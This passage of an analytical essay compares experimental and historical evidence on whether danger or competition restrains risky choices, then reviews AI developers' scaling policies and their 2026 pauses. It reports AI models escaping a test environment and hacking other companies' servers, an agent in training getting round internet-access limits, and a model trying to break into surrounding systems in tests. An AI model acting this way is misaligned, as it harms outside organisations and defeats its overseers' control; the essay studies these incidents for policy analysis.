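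Choosing Unsafe also created a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds ran a 20% risk. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under these rules.

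| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice, against a rival who makes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once beats a rival who never does and takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk, so a single unsafe choice is tempting at all three risk levels. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they do much worse at the 60% and 90% levels than if both had stayed safe.

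Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference could still be about six percentage points in either direction.

The researchers added the 10% level later, and participants there chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This gap is significant in a simple test, but that test treats the two members of a pair as if they had played independently. South Africans also made up 69% of the participants at the 10% level and 23% at the 60% level. The gap is no longer significant in regressions that account for pairing and nationality. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that danger restrained participants.

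Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a registered test, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The link was weaker and narrowly missed significance in the kind of model they had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline.

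The finding in the paper's title is more fragile. Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play in only one of four versions of the main analysis, and that estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. The finding could also be explained without fear of falling behind. A player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback, so one who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for choosing Unsafe at no risk.

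Every race had two players, so none of these findings is an effect of the number of rivals. The risk was also private, since a setback took away the unsafe winner's earnings but not the rival's.

### When everyone shares the loss

In other experiments, called collective-risk games, players have to pay to prevent a disaster that would hit all of them. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each member of a six-person group received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

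A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk of disaster is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. Preventing the disaster clearly makes the group richer only when the risk is 90%.

When the risk was 90%, half the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At the two lower risk levels, groups generally failed. Every group had six players, so the difference was clearly due to the danger. But half the groups failed even at 90% risk, when each member of a successful group could expect to keep five times as much as if nobody had paid.

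Players may also need time to develop habits of restraint. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes a longer version, run in Spain in 2018, in which groups of six made one decision a day for 28 days while the risk changed. Szekely and colleagues, who ran it, found that higher risk strengthened the players' shared norm of contributing, and that stronger norms held up better when the risk changed.

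Players in Milinski's game know exactly how much their group must contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges before making their choices.

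For some groups the threshold was 150 chips. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent the disaster by doing the same. That costs €6 and saves €15, so each player wants to contribute if the rest do.

For other groups, a spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had made their choices. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip's ordinary benefit brings the total to €0.20. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs its buyer €1. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player wants someone else to buy the chip.

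The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster 18 times out of 20, and it made no significant difference whether the loss was exactly €15 or could be anything from €10 to €20. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold suffered the disaster. They proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought only about half as many chips, and most players bought fewer than they had pledged.

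AI developers are more like the groups that failed, because nobody knows what level of capability would make a system catastrophically dangerous. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, can see the safe level and stop at it. Developers who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible might still fail to stop together if they disagree about how close it is.

More precise knowledge of the threshold could help even if it is imperfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large. A further experiment strongly supported this prediction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than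 when there is none.

### Larger groups

Milinski and his colleagues varied the risk of loss but kept the group size fixed. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, varied the group size and kept the risk at 50%. They put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of three, seven or eleven, with a target that always came to two units per person per round. In some groups, players could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds to show one another how they felt about the game and whether they expected to succeed.

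| Players in the group | Groups that succeeded without communication | Groups that succeeded with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

There were only eight to eleven groups of each kind, but two repetitions, one with volunteers from 33 nations, gave nearly the same success rates. Larger groups failed much more often. Communication helped groups of every size, but most groups of eleven still failed.

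However, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between small and large groups in how much each person contributed. The effect of group size on success could be mostly statistical. Suppose people contribute 1.8 units per round on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between people, and the group needs an average of 2. A group of three would reach the target about 28% of the time, because one generous member can make up for the others. A group of eleven would reach it only about 13% of the time, because its average is rarely far from 1.8. More holders can therefore make failure more likely even if each is as careful as before, as in the calculation for independent holders in the first section.

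In these games, a generous player can compensate for a selfish one by paying double. If one reckless AI developer could cause a catastrophe alone, other developers could not compensate in this way, so the number of developers may matter more than the number of players does in the games.

Experiments without a threshold give mixed results on group size. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a standard game where people pay into a shared fund, but less in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. According to *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, earlier experiments on shared funds found that larger groups contributed more when each member got back 30% of any contribution, but less when each got back 75%.

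The effect of group size is hard to isolate, partly because changing the size also changes what a contribution is worth. If each contribution is worth the same amount to every member, adding members raises its total value. If the total stays fixed, each member's share shrinks and selfishness becomes more tempting. When *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* kept the total fixed, groups of 20 cooperated less but groups of 40 did not. Gan faced the same choice when modelling AI labs, because a new lab may add a hazard of its own or take a share of a fixed total.

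### Nuclear strikes in surveys and wargames

In survey experiments on nuclear weapons, the people at risk are foreigners. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Different respondents read different estimates of each strike's chance of success.

Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely than the conventional one to destroy the target. Those who opposed it seemed to do so mainly because it might set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Such a precedent is dangerous only if other states have nuclear weapons. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, which counts against a taboo, at least among ordinary Americans.

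In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war in which the United States faces a choice modelled on President Truman's in 1945. Iran has attacked the United States, and the Americans will probably win a ground war but are expected to lose 20,000 troops. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. A majority of Americans put protecting the troops and winning the war first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians.

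The United States is in effect the only nuclear power in this scenario, since Iran cannot reply with nuclear weapons. The weapon's destructiveness did not restrain most respondents, which counts against the idea that harm to others is enough to make people cautious. Because nothing in the scenario threatened respondents personally, the result does not show whether harm to themselves would be enough.

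*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied the numbers in the same scenario. Its 2,957 American participants read either a forecast of troop deaths in the ground war, ranging from 100 to 40,000, or a description of political damage with no figure for deaths. They then chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. Later, they all saw both strikes side by side and chose again.

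People became more willing to use the bomb as the number of American troops at risk rose. But even with 100 troops at risk, the strike that would kill two million had significant support. Some people who were appalled at killing 100,000 civilians also came to support that strike as the lesser evil when they compared it with the larger one. A more destructive option can therefore make people more willing to use a less destructive one.

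Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that surveys have produced impressive, though contested, evidence that norms have limited influence on public attitudes, but argues that the theory behind this research is faulty.

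Officials may also be more careful than the public. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) pointed out that virtually nobody in either party in Washington was seriously discussing using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, although some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier.

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined officials' behaviour more directly, using declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials and officers played out imaginary crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and their reasons included fear of escalation, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness and concern for the country's reputation.

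The officials in the wargames argued with colleagues for hours and faced opponents who could respond, while survey respondents chose alone between two options. Some of the officials' restraint may therefore come from the setting rather than from who they were. Governments also did not randomly assign the level of danger or the number of nuclear powers across the games, so the records are better evidence of how officials reason than of what causes restraint.

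### Simulated AI races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a wargame in which teams play governments and AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024, and an independent expert asked the three lead facilitators what tended to happen in them.

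The companies generally raced. They emphasized safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Players very often stole model weights or research secrets. The teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and in many races the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even after an agreement. Good outcomes almost always depended on coordination between competitors.

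This is weak evidence about the number effect. The game starts with at least four competitors in race-like conditions, so it is unsurprising that players race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no comparison group with a single developer, did not randomly vary the danger, and relied on the facilitators' memories. Still, the game is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, so the results suggest that people who have just heard about the danger may race anyway.

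### Who bears the harm, and who is playing

These experiments disagree partly because they differ in who bears the harm. Suppose a risky step earns a player g and adds q to the chance of a disaster in which that player would lose L. If the risk is private, the step is worthwhile only if g exceeds qL. If g is 4, q is 5% and L is 100, the expected loss is 5, so the player holds back.

If all players would suffer the same disaster, as in the AI Impacts game, the presence of rivals can weaken this fear. Suppose the other players cause the disaster with probability Q, independently of the player's own risk, q. The step then adds only q(1 − Q) to the chance of disaster. If Q is 50%, the expected loss from taking the step falls from 5 to 2.5, so the same player now takes it.

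The races in Domingos and Han's experiment did not include a shared disaster, so a reckless rival did not reduce the value of caution in this way. With a shared disaster, players might have copied unsafe rivals even more. But each player would also have had a reason to want its rival to be safe, which could have helped them cooperate. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Harm that falls only on foreigners restrains a player only as much as the player cares about them, and this concern may grow more slowly than the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* calls this "psychic numbing" and suggests that people may even care less as more die. If so, a weapon that kills twenty times as many people would produce much less than twenty times the restraint.

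Experiments with students playing for money are suitable for testing a model because they can show whether people understand an incentive and respond to it. They show less about how a company's board would weigh billions of dollars against a small chance of catastrophe. Online workers are more varied than students, but they play quickly and for small sums. Of the 471 people Domingos and Han recruited, 27 failed the comprehension test and 87 ran out of time before the race.

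National surveys measure what the public would tolerate, which influences a government's choices but doesn't determine them. Officials know the subject and the pressures of the job, but few of them take part in studies, and the consequences are still imaginary. Representatives may also play differently from people acting for themselves. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a collective-risk game in which groups could re-elect or replace the people who decided for them. The groups chose representatives who pressured the other side into cooperating. A chief executive who answers to investors may likewise behave differently from a study volunteer who answers to nobody.

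### Varying danger and numbers together

Milinski's team always used groups of six and Wang's team always used a 50% risk, so neither experiment shows whether larger groups need a higher risk before they contribute. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* varied both group size and risk in a computer simulation where successful strategies spread. Larger groups began to contribute only at higher levels of risk. As of 2012, nobody had tested this prediction on people.

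Researchers could test this directly by adapting Domingos and Han's race. They would randomly assign participants to play alone, in pairs or in groups of eight, with a low, medium or high chance that unsafe play ends the game and everyone loses their earnings. A lone player would win the prize either way, so choosing Unsafe would bring only higher payments per round. The pure danger explanation predicts that unsafe play falls as the risk rises, by the same amount however many people are playing. The racing version predicts a steep fall among lone players and a much smaller one in groups of eight.

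To also test the checking version, some groups would need a way to punish unsafe players. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of a lead, for example by starting some groups level and giving one player a head start in others. They would need one version in which each new player adds risk and another in which the players split a fixed total risk. In every version, they should record how often each player chooses Unsafe and how often the group suffers a disaster, since Wang's results suggest that disasters can become more frequent even if players don't choose Unsafe more often.

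Such an experiment would need many participants, because it has to measure how the effect of danger changes with group size. Suppose researchers test only two group sizes, pairs and groups of eight, at two levels of risk, and want an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the effect of danger between the two sizes. If the rate of unsafe play varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 125 groups in each of the four conditions. That comes to 2,500 participants, more than seven times as many as Domingos and Han analysed.

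## What AI developers have promised and done

AI developers have far more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments, and they test their own systems for danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published policies on when they would hold back. In 2026 these three companies and Meta stopped some training or withheld models, so we can compare what developers promised with what they did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it has a lead

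Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment matched the danger explanation, since it depended on what a model could do and not on who else had one. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite in which some promises depend on competitors.

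The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It says that the total risk depends on what all developers do, so one company's pause could backfire. If the others continued without strong precautions, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

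An appendix lists when Anthropic promises to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are close but can all make the same strong argument about their own models, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless.

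In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic promises to burn a lead but not to drop out of the race. This is very close to the racing version of the distribution explanation. The number of competitors also matters, because a single careless one releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all of them would do so is 64% with two competitors and 33% with five.

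A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could be extremely good at hacking without meeting this definition.

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. These protections, which include filters on the model's answers and checks on users, cost far less than falling behind would. Anthropic therefore promises the cheaper forms of restraint unconditionally but makes the most expensive one depend on what its rivals do.

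Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances. In its policy, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, and in an April note it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But this permits a pause without requiring one, and an outsider could not hold the company to pausing.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks people had read too much into the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise it, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if its rivals did not. So the change in 2026 was smaller than a comparison of the main promises suggests, though the condition about rivals, previously a warning,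 became central to the policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Nothing suggests that the decision was dishonest, but a rule that discourages a developer from recognizing a danger may weaken the restraint it is meant to produce.

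### What OpenAI and Google allow if rivals are careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. This rule doesn't depend on OpenAI having a lead, so it is closer than Anthropic's rule to the explanation that danger itself restrains developers.

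Under another clause, if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

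Two developers with this clause could not weaken each other's safeguards, because neither could relax its own below the other's. But if a third developer had weak safeguards, both could lower theirs almost to its level.

A developer that did not care about winning might still want such a clause, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once anyone can get it from a competitor. The clause therefore reflects both a motive to race and a reasonable concern about how much good restraint does, and we can't tell from the text which mattered more to OpenAI.

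Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider other public models when deciding whether to release one that people could misuse. Google states that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It does not attach OpenAI's conditions, such as announcing the change or staying more protective than the other developer.

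For models that could automate AI research, Google's list of considerations for deployment does not include what rivals have released. This makes sense if the main worry is losing control, because each additional system that might escape adds its own risk, whereas a second public model that can help make a poison adds little to the danger from the first. But Google requires these deployment safeguards only for outside release and high-risk internal use, not for further development. It also warns that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

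### Disputes over compliance

Companies interpret their own policies, and OpenAI's interpretation has been controversial. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute from February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach a High rating for hacking ability. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not added the required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

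The framework's text supports both sides. Its list of safeguards for High hacking ability includes protection against misbehaviour in large-scale internal use, without mentioning independence, but its description of the risk refers to models that can work independently for long periods. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading, in which this protection is required only for models that can also work independently.

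A similar dispute concerns the staff who apply the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to decide what to do about Astra while its rules for such models were unfinished.

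### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers. The table lists what developers stopped or withheld between that disclosure and the end of September.

The summer entries for OpenAI come mainly from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The late September entries come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) and Arab News' *Google restricts access to new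 AI model over safety concerns*.

The last column relies mostly on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis gives AI models. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

| Developer and date | What it found | What it stopped or withheld, and for how long | What continued | Position |
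|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its models had broken into another company | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Level with Anthropic by early September |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking | Astra work that did not meet new security rules; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules | Level with Anthropic by early September |
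| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Lower-risk training | Level with OpenAI by early September |
| OpenAI, 3 September | Astra had reached Critical | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, except for chosen testers | Release of Astra to paying customers | Level with Anthropic |
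| Meta, by 15 September | Safety and security concerns about a Muse model | The model's launch | Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down | Not in first place |
| OpenAI, late September | An agent in training had got round limits on internet access | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, until it trusts its new safeguards | Work without tools | Behind Anthropic |
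| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits set for it | The model's planned October release | GPT-6 Astra, which was already out | Behind Anthropic |
| Google, 30 September | Hackers might misuse Gemini 4 Argon | General release, while it gathers feedback from testers | Access for vetted security experts and the US government | Claims a leading ability to find software flaws |

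Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. News agencies disagree about what prompted OpenAI's late-September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent in the table, and the Associated Press to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

About half of these cases concern release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped any training, and each stopped only part of it. OpenAI also released the most dangerous model, Astra, to many more people than its testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and the most capable it had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers would get it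 within days. OpenAI delayed the release and changed its terms because of the danger, but still went ahead with it.

Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, with sections on outside testing and on a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Neither Google's report nor the Model Spec is restraint in the strict sense.

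### How much the pauses cost

A pause is stronger evidence of restraint the more it sets the developer back. OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

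Gan's model of competing labs gives a rough estimate of how such a delay affects a developer's chance of winning. In his main example, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. If three labs are level and one loses two weeks, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 32.6%. If it loses six weeks, about as long as OpenAI could have held back its largest run after the July incident, its chance falls to about 31%. These numbers depend on an assumption about how much a head start matters, but a delay of a few weeks seems to lower a company's chance only slightly, even in a close race.

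Monitoring may be a greater burden in the long run than the two-week pause because it has no end date. OpenAI now uses automated systems to watch its models during training and testing, and estimates that these add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work they monitor. With the same hardware, it can therefore do about a sixth less of that work. A rival that did not monitor its models would avoid this reduction.

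When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Anthropic had recently overtaken it on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's policy would not have required OpenAI to hold back, because OpenAI had no lead to give up. But the index covers only released models. GPT-6.1 Astra might have put OpenAI back in front, in which case the company gave up more than its ranking suggests. Or the model might have been too unreliable for customers to want, in which case OpenAI gave up less.

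### Stricter rules for a more dangerous model

OpenAI's August rules are a better comparison than its pauses because the company treated two of its models differently at the same time. It required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High for hacking. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra and with specialised hacking models.

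OpenAI had the same rivals in both cases, but it was more careful with the more dangerous model. This is the clearest sign in the companies' conduct that danger itself restrains developers. Glaese described the principle in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, which quotes her as saying that OpenAI's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

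However, the comparison mostly concerns precautions. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new rules, intending to resume it once it did, and released the model a few weeks later. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar systems from other developers. OpenAI's leaders were therefore thinking about both the danger and their rivals. Because we can observe OpenAI with only one set of rivals, we cannot tell how much stricter its rules would have been without any.

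The precautions also made it easier to go ahead with a release. In one of OpenAI's simulated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. In tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%. If these results carry over to real use, a model with more dangerous abilities may be less dangerous to release. However, OpenAI designed and ran both tests and had a commercial reason to want good results.

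### Did rivals' progress widen access to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. This case is a rough test of whether the number of developers with a dangerous capability affects their restraint, because the model's abilities stayed the same while OpenAI and Google developed systems that were also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic should have widened access as they caught up if it was cautious only because it was ahead, and left access unchanged if it was cautious only because of the danger.

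Access to the Preview does not seem to have widened much. Arab News still described it as restricted to a small number of organisations at the start of October, four weeks after OpenAI released Astra. On its face, this supports the view that access is restricted because of the Preview's dangerous capabilities.

There are three reasons to doubt this. "A small number" could have grown without anyone noticing. OpenAI had withheld Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers, so they could not simply get from OpenAI what Anthropic refused them. OpenAI's Critical rating comes from its own tests, which do not show whether Astra and the Preview are equally good at hacking.

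Most importantly, Anthropic had little commercial reason to open up the Preview, because by June it had publicly released newer Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. That release came before OpenAI rated any model Critical, so a rival reaching that level cannot explain it. Better safeguards could explain it, as could competition from rivals below that level. The restriction on the Preview is consistent with the danger explanation, but would be much stronger evidence for it if Anthropic had offered the public nothing similar.

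Google's decision in September is useful for the same reason. It withheld Argon from the public even though Astra was already on sale. Its own framework would have allowed it to argue that releasing another such model would add little risk. Google may have thought Argon was still dangerous. But both of its main rivals had also limited access to hacking abilities, so Google lost little by doing the same, and offering wider access than they did might have attracted criticism.

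### Other reasons to hold back

Companies held back partly to protect themselves. OpenAI's framework warns that a Critical model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A company that can't contain its models also can't trust its own tests and records. Fear of that harm would restrain a developer even if no other company had such a model. Most of what OpenAI did in August fits this motive, since it isolated its systems from one another and from the internet.

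Liability and reputation are also plausible motives, because the July break-in harmed another company and became public. OpenAI would have had to worry about damages claims and losing customers' trust even if it had no competitors in AI. Reputation can also make restraint profitable, because a company that says a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises how powerful the model is.

Customers such as banks and hospitals have reason to want limits on who can use the new models, because experts fear that criminals could use them to hack such organisations. But these customers also need the models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak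 Blue.

Governments can compel developers to hold back or encourage them to. In June the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its public Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no choice, so this was not restraint on its part. The government then set up a voluntary process for checking the most powerful models before release, and Google gave the government early access to Argon. OpenAI has legal duties under the EU's AI Act, which it covers in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. After June, any American developer had reason to think that releasing a dangerous model carelessly might lead the government to step in.

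These motives weaken the case for the pure danger explanation, because they depend on reactions from outside the company. But they give little support to the racing explanation, because courts, customers and regulators can punish a developer however many rivals it has. The motives may also help explain why the companies paused despite close competition.

The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than capability alone. OpenAI trained models with High hacking ability for months before July without announcing a comparable pause, then stopped training after an incident that outsiders could see. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are the best counterexample, because the model had not taken part in the break-in and OpenAI acted on test results. But OpenAI made that decision within weeks of the incident, when it was already tightening its rules.

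### "We cannot slow down alone"

While they were pausing, several developers also argued that slowing down required cooperation. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

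The commitment to evaluators does little to weaken a developer's position in the race, so Anthropic could, unsurprisingly, make it alone. The other two steps need partners by definition. The essay is therefore good evidence that Amodei wanted an agreement, but weaker evidence that Anthropic couldn't slow down without one. A company that would rather not slow down also has an obvious reason to say it can't do so alone.

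The evaluators could still make it easier for developers to slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but only if competitors see and trust their reports. Evaluators who report only to the company that hosts them may improve its precautions but won't reassure its rivals.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to police the risks of their own systems. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures restricts how quickly a company trains or releases models. The accord also can't be enforced in court, so signing it did little to reduce a company's reasons to fear a careless rival.

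The contrary reading is that developers had already slowed down on their own. OpenAI stopped training in the summer without an agreement or any promise that Anthropic or Google would do the same. Anthropic held back its riskier training even though its policy did not commit it to pausing in a close race. Meta delayed a model despite Zuckerberg's warning in August about falling behind foreign competitors. All three acted as if some risks were worth avoiding whatever their competitors did.

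OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer, so each probably lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. There is no sign that they arranged this, but both had just learned that their models could break into other organisations' systems. Companies that discover the same danger at about the same time can slow down together without an agreement.

Developers have slowed down alone, but the claim that they can't may still hold for long pauses. A developer loses little by pausing for a few weeks, even when its rivals are level with it. Pausing for a year might lose it the race, and Anthropic does not promise that kind of delay in its policy unless it is well ahead or its competitors are careful too. The longest pause with a known end date, on OpenAI's largest training run, lasted about six weeks at most. OpenAI set no end date for the pause it announced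 in late September, so that pause is a better test of whether a developer can slow down alone, particularly if its competitors keep training.

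## How cheap copying changes the argument

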